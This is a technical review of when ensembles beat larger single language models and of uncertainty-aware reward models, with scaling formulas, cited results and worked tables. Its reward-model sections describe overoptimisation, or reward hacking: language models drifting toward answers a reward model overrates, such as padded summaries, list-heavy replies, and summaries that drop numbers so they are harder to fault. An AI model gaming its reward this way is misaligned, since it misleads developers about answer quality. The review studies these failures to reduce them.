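Ensemble members can also be too small. Even an unlimited number of 150-million-parameter models would stay above 3.43. This matches the pattern among image classifiers, where a small network gains more from extra size than from a second copy.

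The researchers repeated the experiment with up to 1.6 billion tokens, and their fitted trends predict that the advantage persists with more text. They also estimated that the standard method would need 2.09 times as much text to match the loss of one well-regularised model with 1.4 billion parameters, 3.75 times as much to match an ensemble of five, and 5.17 times as much to reach the combined limit of 3.17.

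### Putting the compute limit back

The fitted curves allow a rough comparison at a given compute budget, which a limit at infinite compute does not. The comparison has to account for the number of training passes. The best single models with 600 million or more parameters were trained for 8 passes, the 300-million-parameter models for 16, and members tuned for ensembling for about 32. For even larger single models, the table uses an assumed 8 passes.

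| Ensemble | Loss | Single model with the same training compute | Loss from the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two members of 300 million, 16 passes | about 3.46 | 1.2 billion parameters | about 3.47 |
| Four members of 300 million, 32 passes | 3.37 | 4.8 billion parameters | about 3.44 |

The two-member ensemble and the larger model it is compared with have nearly the same loss, but the ensemble needs half as much compute to run. The four-member ensemble has a clearer advantage in loss over its larger counterpart, with a quarter of the parameters. However, no one trained the 4.8-billion-parameter model, so its loss is estimated by extending the curve well beyond the largest model tested.

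That curve is the weakest part of the argument. The researchers fitted its three constants to four model sizes. The largest model also has fewer layers than the second largest, 16 instead of 24, because they used their software's preset designs. They doubt that this matters much once weight decay is tuned, but a better design might lower the limit for single models. Repeating the fits with three seeds changed the estimated limits by at most 0.02, which suggests that random variation has little effect but doesn't test the choice of design.

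Better regularisation could lower the limit too. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) added a second training loss to models trained on 100 million tokens with the same kind of strong weight decay. For this second loss, the model predicts the next token after some of the earlier ones have been hidden at random. The change lowered the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model from 3.347 to 3.317, but that of a 72-million-parameter model by only about 0.006. Since larger models gained more, the curve for single models might keep falling for longer with this method. Xu and colleagues did not test ensembles, whose members might also benefit.

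The ensembles' advantage carried over to ordinary benchmarks. An ensemble of five models with 300 million parameters each averaged 63.0% on three sets of science and common-sense questions, while a single model with 1.4 billion parameters averaged 60.7%. But neither the benchmarks nor the loss measures robustness. The held-out text comes from the same source as the training text, and *Pre-training under infinite compute* reports no tests of calibration or tests on shifted data.

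The researchers also continued training a released 3-billion-parameter model on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. One copy averaged 35.8% on three mathematics tests, and an ensemble of eight copies averaged 40.6%. A model soup, which averages the copies' weights, did slightly better. Averaging weights works here only because the copies start from the same pretrained model. When the researchers averaged the weights of models trained separately from scratch, the resulting model performed close to random guessing.

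### Distilling an ensemble into one model

A team can also use an ensemble only during training, by distilling it into a single student model. The researchers did this in three steps:

1. They trained an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models, which had a loss of 3.32.
2. They had the members generate about 10 billion tokens of text without a prompt. Text from individual members produced a better student than text from the averaged ensemble.
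3. They trained a new 300-million-parameter model from scratch on a mixture of nine parts generated text to one part original text.

The student's loss was 3.36, compared with 3.57 for the best model of the same size trained directly. The student kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement and needed an eighth of the ensemble's compute to run. Its loss was also below the estimated limit for single models of any size.

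Much of this gain is possible without an ensemble. A student taught by one 300-million-parameter model reached a loss of 3.43, two-thirds of the way from 3.57 to 3.36. The researchers cite a theory that such a student implicitly combines its teacher's knowledge with what it learns from its own random starting point. The student also needed the original text. In a separate test, a student trained only on generated text had a loss of 4.07, worse than its teacher's 3.71.

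### Why repeated text favours ensembles

*A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* explains the benefit of ensembling on repeated data with a random-feature model. All members train on the same examples, in the same order, for many passes. As before, averaging divides the seed variance by the number of members but leaves the error they share. When each member has as many features as there are examples, and the labels have no noise, the seed variance eventually grows with the square root of training time while the shared error stays bounded. Training for longer therefore harms a single model but can help a large ensemble, as these made-up figures illustrate:

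| | Shared error | Seed variance | One model | Four members | Sixteen members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After a few passes | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.205 |
| After many passes | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.193 |

One model and the four-member ensemble should stop early, while the sixteen-member ensemble should continue.

The theory also shows how to divide extra compute between more members and longer training when member size is fixed. If the correct prediction depends mainly on the strongest patterns in the data, 16 times the compute should go into about four times as many members, each trained about four times as long. If weaker patterns matter more, nearly all the extra compute should go into more members.

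At low budgets, the models have not reused the data enough for seed variance to matter, and their small size limits them more. This would explain why, in the paper's simulations, widening a single model of limited width worked better at low budgets and ensembling worked better at high ones. The theory uses early stopping but no ridge penalty, so a well-regularised wide model might do better than the theory predicts.

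The researchers found the same pattern in language models trained for up to 40 passes on 100 million tokens. An ensemble of four 85-million-parameter models had a loss 0.16 lower than one 340-million-parameter model. Across six member sizes, the advantage of four-member ensembles ranged from 0.12 to 0.20. Four-member ensembles also took about 1.45 times as many passes as a single member to reach their lowest loss.

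None of these language models used weight decay, which probably exaggerates the ensembles' advantage. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, tuned weight decay lowered the best single-model loss by about 0.3, roughly twice the gap here, although the two studies used different text and models. The comparison also counts the compute for all 40 passes for every model, even though the largest single model reached its lowest loss after six. Stopping that model early would free compute for a larger one, but the fitted curve is so flat that a single model would have to be more than ten times larger to close a gap of 0.15. Overfitting may cause some of that flatness.

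Training complete copies may not be the most efficient way to get different models from the same text. *q0* (2026) describes a method that produces a population of complementary models from a single budget of repeated passes over the text, and reports that the method matches a strong ensemble with far fewer passes.

### Disagreement falls more slowly than loss

With enough fresh text, overfitting matters much less, and the alternative to an ensemble is a larger model that can still improve a lot with training. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues studied this case with 72 groups of released models, from 7 million to 671 billion parameters per member, and with their own small character models. As in their branching experiments, they measured disagreement by the gain from averaging.

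The Delphi family, which has three copies of each model, illustrates the trend. At 447 million parameters, averaging the copies lowered the loss from 0.665 to 0.644 per byte, a gain of 0.021. At 9.7 billion parameters, it lowered the loss from 0.446 to 0.435, a gain of 0.011. The gain fell by about half, while the reducible loss fell by an estimated 63%. The larger Delphi models also trained on more text, so size does not explain the whole change.

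In every family with a fitted trend, disagreement fell more slowly than reducible loss as models grew. Disagreement was proportional to N^−γ, with γ between about 0.08 and 0.20, and reducible loss to N^−η, with η between about 0.16 and 0.31, where N is model size. With exponents of 0.15 and 0.30, for example, doubling a model's size lowers its disagreement by 10% and its reducible loss by 19%. After an early phase, more training text hardly changed disagreement in the character models. Lengthening the preceding text beyond a moderate length also had little effect in most of the released models.

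### When a pair overtakes a larger model

These trends imply a size beyond which two models do better than one model of twice the size. Suppose a model with N parameters has a loss of

floor + a / N^α + a term for the amount of training data,

where the floor is the irreducible loss that no model can avoid. Suppose also that averaging an unlimited number of copies would lower the loss by c / N^γ. The two ways to use a doubled budget, with the same training data, then compare as follows:

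1. A second copy lowers the loss by c / (2N^γ). An ensemble of S members gets a fraction 1 − 1/S of the full gain, which is half for a pair.
2. Doubling the model's size instead lowers the loss by a(1 − 2^−α) / N^α. The floor and the data term stay the same, so they cancel.
3. The pair wins when its gain is larger, which happens when N^(α−γ) > 2(a/c)(1 − 2^−α).

If α is larger than γ, this condition always holds once N is large enough. The crossover size is

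N* = [2(a/c)(1 − 2^−α)]^(1/(α−γ)).

If α = 0.30, γ = 0.15 and a is four times c, with N measured in billions, the bracket equals 1.50. Raising it to the power 1/0.15, or about 6.7, gives a crossover at 15 billion parameters per member. The table shows the gains around that point for a = 0.10 and c = 0.025.

| Parameters per member | Gain from a second copy | Gain from doubling the size |
|---|---|---|
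| 1 billion | 0.0125 | 0.0188 |
| 15 billion | 0.0083 | 0.0083 |
| 100 billion | 0.0063 | 0.0047 |

If a is eight times c, the crossover moves to about 1.5 trillion parameters. Doubling the ratio multiplies the crossover size by 100, because the formula raises the ratio to a high power. A modest error in either trend can therefore change whether the crossover falls within the size range of today's models.

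When a/c is 4, giving the single model more data as well as more parameters raises the crossover from 15 to 21 billion parameters. A third ensemble member is harder to justify than a second. With the same constants and fixed data, three members outperform two larger ones only once each of the three has about 285 billion parameters.

### What the measured ensembles show

Most of the ensembles that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested on general text did worse than the larger single model, sometimes by a wide margin. In the Pythia family, where every model trained on 300 billion tokens, an ensemble of nine models with 162 million parameters each had a loss of 0.627. A single model with 405 million parameters averaged 0.588, with less than a third of the ensemble's total parameters.

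The gap generally narrowed as models grew, as the formula predicts. In the DataDecide family, one pair had already caught up. The researchers chose the pair and its rivals before running the test:

| | Training tokens per model | Loss per byte |
|---|---|---|
| Two models of 371 million parameters | 29.5 billion | 0.5594 |
| One model of 759 million | 29.5 billion | 0.5650 |
| One model of 598 million | 36.7 billion | 0.5594 |

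The pair's loss was 0.0056 lower than that of the larger model trained on the same amount of data, with a 95% interval of 0.0035 to 0.0077. Neither member beat that model by itself. But the pair only tied with the 598-million-parameter model, which was trained on more data with almost the same compute and needs about 20% less compute to run. A team that can get more text would therefore have little reason to choose the pair for its loss alone.

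Even the win on equal data is tentative. The comparison uses released checkpoints from different stages of their training schedules, and no one trained the larger models to completion at these budgets. A completed run of the 759-million-parameter model on the same data might have reached a lower loss. The intervals cover variation between test passages but not between training runs.

### How uncertain the crossover is

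Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimate how many parameters each member of a pair needs before the pair outperforms a single larger model. For Pythia, where the single model is twice the size of each member and trained on the same data, the estimate is between 2.9 trillion and 1,600 trillion. For DataDecide, where the pair and the single model use equal training compute, it is between 20 billion and 750 billion. The largest models whose disagreement they measured have 671 billion parameters, so the DataDecide crossover might lie within current model sizes, while the Pythia crossover lies beyond the measured range.

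These ranges come entirely from uncertainty about the irreducible loss. The researchers consider values from 0.260 to 0.334 per byte, the upper value being the lowest loss any model in their tests achieved. Suppose a tenfold increase in size lowers a model's loss from 0.50 to 0.45. If the irreducible loss is 0.26, the reducible loss falls from 0.24 to 0.19, or by 21%. If it is 0.33, the reducible loss falls from 0.17 to 0.12, or by 29%. A higher irreducible loss therefore implies a faster decline from the same measurements, which brings the crossover closer.

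If the loss floor were low enough, the trend would reverse and ensembles would capture a shrinking share of the reducible loss. For the released families, this happens at floors below about 0.14 to 0.20, outside the range the researchers consider plausible. The direction of the trend is therefore more certain than the location of the crossover.

Even if the floor were known, the two trends could not both continue indefinitely. If disagreement kept falling more slowly than reducible loss, averaging would eventually have to remove more than the whole reducible loss, which is impossible. The researchers also fitted a version in which only the loss left after averaging follows a power law, and it matched the current measurements about equally well. Under that version, an unlimited ensemble of trillion-parameter models would remove between 13% and 33% of their reducible loss, depending on the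 model family. Telling the two versions apart would require larger groups of separately trained models.

### Specialised text

The ensembles did better on unusual text. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested them on chemical formulas written as strings of characters, records of chess games, folk tunes in a text notation, and computer-checkable mathematics. Disagreement among ensemble members was often several times higher than on web text, and many ensembles had a lower loss than a single model with the same budget.

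This may be because higher disagreement means a larger c in the crossover formula. With exponents of 0.30 and 0.15, doubling c while a stays the same makes the crossover size 100 times smaller. But larger models may also gain more on specialised text, which would increase a.

This is the most relevant language-model result for a team concerned with robustness. It seems to conflict with the image experiments by Abe and colleagues, in which ensembles did no better on shifted data than single networks that performed equally well on ordinary data. An ensemble that does worse than a larger model on web text but better on chess records would not fit that pattern.

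The evidence is still thin. Each kind of text had only 32 test passages, and some of them may have appeared in the models' training data. The study also did not fit a line relating ordinary to specialised loss, which would show whether the ensembles had effective robustness. A little extra training on chess records might help a single model more than adding a second copy would, but the study did not test this.

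### Why the random-feature theorem points the other way

Ruben and colleagues proved that, with a tuned ridge penalty, splitting a fixed number of random features among several models never helps. The predicted crossover contradicts this mainly because disagreement between language models falls so slowly as they grow. In a random-feature model with far more features than examples, doubling the size roughly halves the seed variance, as does averaging two copies, so the larger model loses nothing by comparison. In a language model with γ = 0.15, doubling the size lowers disagreement by only 10%, which gives averaging an advantage it doesn't have in the theorem's setting.

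At the sizes measured so far, that advantage is usually too small to make up for what a larger model learns. Most results on general text therefore agree with the theorem's ranking, and the conflict comes from extending the trends to larger models.

On repeated text, the experiments themselves conflict. Incomplete regularisation could explain part of the conflict, because the theorem assumes the best possible ridge penalty. *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* used no weight decay. *Pre-training under infinite compute* tuned weight decay carefully but did not try dropout, and the loss that Xu and colleagues added shows that there was room for improvement.

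Feature learning is the other likely explanation. Dern and colleagues showed that an unlimited ensemble of overparameterised random-feature models predicts almost the same as one infinitely wide model. For the language models, the estimated limits of 3.34 and 3.43 differ, which suggests that the ensemble members learned something that a single larger model did not. The researchers point to a theory by Allen-Zhu and Li that would account for this, in which several features can each predict most of the answers and a single network tends to stop after learning one. For example, a model might predict the word "Paris" from a mention of France or from a mention of the Seine. Separately trained members may learn different features, which are combined when their predictions are averaged.

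An early experiment in *Pre-training under infinite compute* is consistent with this explanation. The researchers trained ten models jointly to improve their averaged prediction, so no model had to predict well by itself. The ensemble had ten times as many parameters as a single model, but its loss was only 0.02 lower.

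## When the uncertainty estimate guides a decision

Accuracy and log-loss average over every prediction, whether or not anyone acts on it. But a system may use an uncertainty estimate to choose which example people should label next, which question to leave unanswered, or which score to treat as unreliable. In these cases, an uncertainty method can be worth its compute even if it leaves the average prediction unchanged.

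Suppose two ensembles of ten members each give a 50% chance that people will prefer one chatbot answer to another. In the first, all ten members give 50%, which suggests that people are divided. In the second, five members give 90% and five give 10%, which suggests that the ensemble has not yet learned what people prefer. Both ensembles have a log-loss of 0.69 on this pair of answers, but the second would learn much more from asking people which answer they prefer.

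Much of the evidence on such decisions comes from reward models, which developers use to train chatbots. People compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns from their choices to give each answer a score r. The usual design turns two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

If a reward model scores one answer 2 points higher than another, the higher-scoring answer should win 88% of comparisons. Developers then train the language model to produce high-scoring answers. This causes a distribution shift, because the language model increasingly produces the kinds of answers that the reward model overrates. Past some point, the scores keep rising while the answers get worse. Researchers call this overoptimisation, or reward hacking.

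### Larger reward models

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how this problem changes with size. They used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters, instead of people, to label the comparisons. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels and used each one to improve a language model with 1.2 billion parameters.

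One of their methods was best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the system outputs the one with the highest score. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 answers, a 12-million-parameter reward model ranked "a sponge" first, and the gold model scored that answer at 0.48. With 100 answers, the reward model ranked a description of a tornado first, which the gold model scored at −0.34.

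The researchers measured how far the output had moved from the original language model by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n. If d is its square root, the gold score follows

gold score = d(α − βd).

The constant α sets the initial gain and β sets how quickly overoptimisation cancels it. The score peaks at d = α/(2β), where it reaches α²/(4β). As reward models grew, β fell smoothly. With made-up constants α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is 1.25, at about 1,400 answers. If a larger reward model lowers β to 0.15, the peak rises to 1.67, at about 180,000 answers.

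Training reward models on more comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, models of every size did little better than chance. Gao and colleagues also found weak evidence that two reward models with equal loss on held-out comparisons are equally robust, regardless of their size and how much data they were trained on. They did not test ensembles.

### Penalising disagreement

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, used a similar set-up with a 7-billion-parameter gold model. They fine-tuned five copies of a pretrained model from different seeds, at sizes of 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion parameters. In some experiments they flipped 25% of the labels, to imitate disagreement among human raters. They combined the members' scores in three ways: the mean, the lowest score, and

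mean − λ × variance,

where λ sets the penalty for disagreement. The table shows how these rules treat two made-up answers, with λ = 0.5.

| | Members' scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1, 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.99 |
| Answer B | 1.5, 1.5, 2.0, 2.0, 5.0 | 2.4 | 1.5 | 1.53 |

One member greatly overrates answer B, and that is enough for B to win on the mean. The other two rules prefer A.

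With up to 12,500 answers per prompt, ensembles of 44-million-parameter reward models raised the final gold score by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. The lowest-score and penalty rules showed no overoptimisation, but the mean did when labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, where the language model's weights change, the first two rules also needed a small KL divergence penalty of 0.01 to prevent overoptimisation. A single reward model needed a KL penalty of 0.2, which considerably reduced its final performance.

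Held-out loss would not have predicted these differences. Among five reward models that differed only in seed, the one with the highest loss did not overoptimise, while others with lower losses did. A team therefore can't choose a safe seed by its loss. This does not contradict the trend that Gao and colleagues found across model sizes, where losses varied far more.

The ensembles had five times the parameters of the single models they were compared with, so these gains could partly reflect extra capacity. However, Coste and colleagues found that the gains persisted as members grew. With best-of-n and noisy labels, the penalised ensemble beat single models of the same size as its members on 61.3% of prompts at 7 million parameters and 73.8% at 1.3 billion. They argue that ensembles also take less compute than larger reward models, because an ensemble only needs several fine-tuned copies,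 while a larger model needs compute-intensive pretraining. That holds for a team with no larger pretrained model available. A team that can download one only needs compute to fine-tune and run it, which makes a larger model the natural alternative to an ensemble.

### A nearly matched comparison

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, published enough figures to make that comparison, although they did not make it. They trained reward models from T5, a family of language models, at 220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters. Each ensemble had five members, either pretrained separately or fine-tuned from the same pretrained model. They used a larger T5 reward model to evaluate the results on two tasks, summarising online posts and answering as a helpful assistant.

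The table averages the members' scores. For best-of-n, it shows how often the chosen answer beat one from the original language model. For reinforcement learning (RL), it shows the judge's average reward at the best KL penalty tested.

| Reward model | Total parameters | Summaries, best of 64 | Assistant, best of 32 | Summaries, RL | Assistant, RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small, fine-tuned separately | 1.1 billion | 70.0% | 74.1% | −0.39 | 1.50 |
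| Five small, pretrained separately | 1.1 billion | 72.1% | 75.2% | −0.34 | 1.75 |
| One medium | 0.77 billion | 79.2% | 75.9% | 1.51 | 1.83 |
| Five medium, fine-tuned separately | 3.85 billion | 81.4% | 77.6% | 1.66 | 2.20 |
| Five medium, pretrained separately | 3.85 billion | 85.0% | 79.2% | 2.04 | 2.29 |
| One large | 3 billion | 85.3% | 77.9% | 1.73 | 2.32 |

The medium model beats both ensembles of small models in every column, even though the ensembles have 43% more parameters. At the next size, the separately pretrained ensemble does better than the single model in two columns and slightly worse in two, with 28% more parameters. EfficientNet image classifiers showed a similar pattern, with ensembles catching up to single models as their members grew.

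Ensembles that share one pretrained model, the lower-compute kind that Coste and colleagues recommend, do worse than the larger single model in all eight comparisons. A team that can get a larger pretrained reward model should therefore probably try it before fine-tuning five copies of a smaller one. The evidence covers only one model family, and the judge was trained on the same human preferences as the models it judged, so it may make the same mistakes.

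The pretraining seed affects how a reward model behaves on unfamiliar answers. On ordinary held-out comparisons, the 25 models of each size had nearly the same accuracy, with a standard deviation below one percentage point on both tasks. But when two models from different pretraining runs each chose the best of 16 answers, they chose different ones 55–61% of the time.

### Errors that every member shares

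Even separately pretrained reward models made some of the same mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues describe several:

- Assistant answers in list form rose to about 50% after training with the ensemble, although only about 8% of answers in the human comparisons were lists, whether people had preferred or rejected them.
- Summaries doubled in length, and the longest passage they copied from the original post also doubled.
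- When the reward was for factual consistency, summaries of news articles became shorter and left out numbers, which made them harder to fault.

A penalty on disagreement cannot prevent errors that all the ensemble's members share. If an answer deserves a score of 1 and all five members give it about 3, then the mean, the lowest score and the penalised mean are all about 3. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a general version of this. As an ensemble grows, the language model trained on it converges to the one that the members' average reward would produce. If that average is biased, adding members does not remove the bias, just as averaging ordinary predictions over seeds does not remove their squared bias.

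Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. They suspect that epinets have the same weakness. A larger reward model might share fewer of these errors with smaller ones, but they examined the list and length problems at only one model size.

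### Cheaper ensembles and the limits of the data

Ensembles are still the most common uncertainty method for reward models, according to *RewardUQ* (2026), and much recent work tries to reduce the compute and memory they need. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) puts ten scoring heads on one model with about 2 billion parameters. Together the heads have 20,480 trainable parameters, and the whole system takes up 9.34 gigabytes, compared with about 90 gigabytes for ten separate models.

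*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reports that three heads on one 1.3-billion-parameter model reduced overoptimisation compared with one head, and reached gold scores similar to those of three full models. Two extra heads need almost no compute, so the comparison with the single model is close to matched for compute, and it favours the uncertainty method. But the full models were fine-tuned copies, not separately pretrained. The heads also share every internal feature, so they can't correct an error that comes from those features.

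Uncertainty estimates can also be used to discard the least certain scores. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) evaluated reward models on the half of the answers with the lowest uncertainty. Ensembles generally did better than a model without uncertainty estimates, which could only be evaluated on a random half, but the gains varied between datasets and measures. This shows that the estimates contain useful information, but not that they improve scores more than a larger reward model would.

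Neither option can make up for missing data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that, in a simplified model, the improvement in true reward is at most

σ √(2 min{D, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where M is the number of comparisons, D the permitted KL divergence, σ the spread of true rewards, and p the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The bound holds however a team uses the comparisons, so it covers single models and ensembles alike. If p = 1 and D is not the limit, going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises the bound by only about 10%.

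The proof assumes that learning about one answer gives no information about any other, but real reward models generalise, and larger ones may do so better. Even so, the predicted dependence on M matched the results of experiments with reward models of 0.6 billion, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model. Aouad and colleagues also assume that the comparisons are chosen without knowledge of the rewards. The bound therefore does not apply to a team that uses uncertainty to choose each comparison after seeing the results of earlier ones, and such a team might learn more from the same number of labels.

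### Choosing which comparisons to collect

*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) reports that the most common rule for neural networks is to ask for a preference between the two options on which an ensemble's members disagree most. But the members can disagree strongly about two bad answers, and learning which is worse does little to improve a chatbot.

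*Efficient Exploration for LLMs* compares this rule with double Thompson sampling, which looks for answers that might be the best. The researchers put ten small heads on a frozen language model, Gemini Nano, and collected comparisons as follows:

1. The language model writes 100 answers to a prompt.
2. The system picks one head at random and selects the answer that head scores highest.
3. It picks another head at random and selects that head's favourite. If this is the same answer, it tries again, up to 30 times, before choosing the second answer at random.
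4. A simulated rater, built on the much larger Gemini Pro, chooses between the two answers.
5. After every 32 comparisons, the system updates the heads.

With about 3,000 comparisons, the method matched the results of 30,000 comparisons between randomly chosen pairs. The disagreement rule did very well at first but later fell far behind.

The most informative alternative to double Thompson sampling used a single head and favoured high-scoring answers. Both methods chose from 100 answers and used the same base network, so their compute was nearly the same, but the single-head method needed many more comparisons. After 40,000 comparisons, the ten heads made much better joint predictions than a single head, but their ordinary log-loss was similar, so a team using only that measure would have seen almost no reason to add the other nine heads.

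The researchers did not vary the size of the base network. Performance levelled off under every method, which they attribute to the reward model's limited capacity. A larger base network might therefore improve every method's final performance, or it might learn faster from random pairs and reduce the advantage of choosing pairs carefully.

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, report a similar saving with a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, which needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match standard training on 200,000. They expect a 1,000-fold advantage at a million comparisons, but that extrapolates far beyond their data. The competing methods had about the same number of parameters, and replacing their linear head with a more complex one did not help, so head size does not explain the gain.

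The tenfold figure, however, measures the combined effect of uncertainty estimates and two other changes. Unlike standard training, the new method updates the reward model and language model after every batch of comparisons, and adds a small constant to the training signal to prevent performance from collapsing. Asghari and colleagues also test an online method without uncertainty estimates, which is the better baseline for judging what the estimates contribute. They did not test a larger Gemma model with the same total compute.

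*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) used an ensemble of small heads to choose among answers from 30 language models. Its best methods look for pairs in which one answer is probably much better than the other. One of them adds a multiple of the heads' standard deviation to one answer's score, subtracts it from the other's, and selects the pair with the largest gap. These methods matched or beat existing ways of building datasets with as little as one-sixth of the labelled data.

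A model did the labelling in these three studies instead of a person. This affects the budget because choosing pairs carefully saves labels but requires generating more answers. The table gives an example based on the tenfold saving, with made-up prices and one cent per generated answer.

| | Random pairs | Pairs chosen with uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 30,000 | 3,000 |
| Answers generated | 60,000 | 300,000 |
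| Total at $1 per comparison | $30,600 | $6,000 |
| Total at 5 cents per comparison | $2,100 | $3,150 |

When human raters cost a dollar per comparison, the uncertainty method cuts the total cost by 80%, but with an inexpensive AI judge, generating the extra answers costs more than the labels it saves. A system could generate fewer answers, as Asghari and colleagues did with 16 per prompt, but it would have fewer good pairs to choose from.

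### Declining to answer

For a system that can decline to answer, *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) defines coverage as the share of inputs the system answers, and selective error as the error rate on those inputs. A team can set a target selective error and maximise coverage, or set a target coverage and minimise selective error.

A larger model usually makes fewer mistakes, but an uncertainty method may be better at identifying the mistakes that remain. Suppose a larger model gets 90 of 100 questions right, a smaller model with an uncertainty method gets 88, and each declines the 20 questions with its lowest confidence scores. If that removes 5 of the larger model's 10 mistakes and 9 of the smaller model's 12, the smaller model is safer at the same coverage despite its lower overall accuracy, with a selective error rate of 3.8% compared with 6.3% for the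 larger model.

The best threshold for declining to answer depends on the consequences of a mistake. If a wrong answer is ten times as bad as declining, the system should decline whenever the chance of error exceeds 10%. This rule requires calibrated probabilities. If a team instead fixes coverage, for example because its staff can review 20 cases a day, only the ranking of cases by uncertainty matters.

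Abstaining when a classifier's top probability is low takes no extra compute, and *Selective Prediction Intervals* (2026) describes this as a strong rule. An added method has to improve on it to justify its extra compute, and dropout ensembles did not improve on it in the survey by Galil and colleagues.

*Reliable Visual Question Answering* (2022) reports a clearer gain on questions about images. The researchers trained a selector, a component added to decide whether the system should answer. At low error rates, the system answered noticeably more questions with the selector than when it relied on the model's own top probability. Adding the selector's training data to the main model's made the main model more accurate, but at low error rates it still answered fewer questions than the version with a selector.

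That experiment gives both options the same data, so it is a fairer test than one that simply adds a selector. But it does not match compute, and it does not show whether a larger model, rather than one with more data, would have closed the gap. More accurate models generally, but not always, had higher coverage at low error rates, which agrees with the survey by Galil and colleagues. The Asymmetric Duos of Zhou and colleagues also raised coverage at high accuracy, but they too were not compared with a larger network of equal compute.
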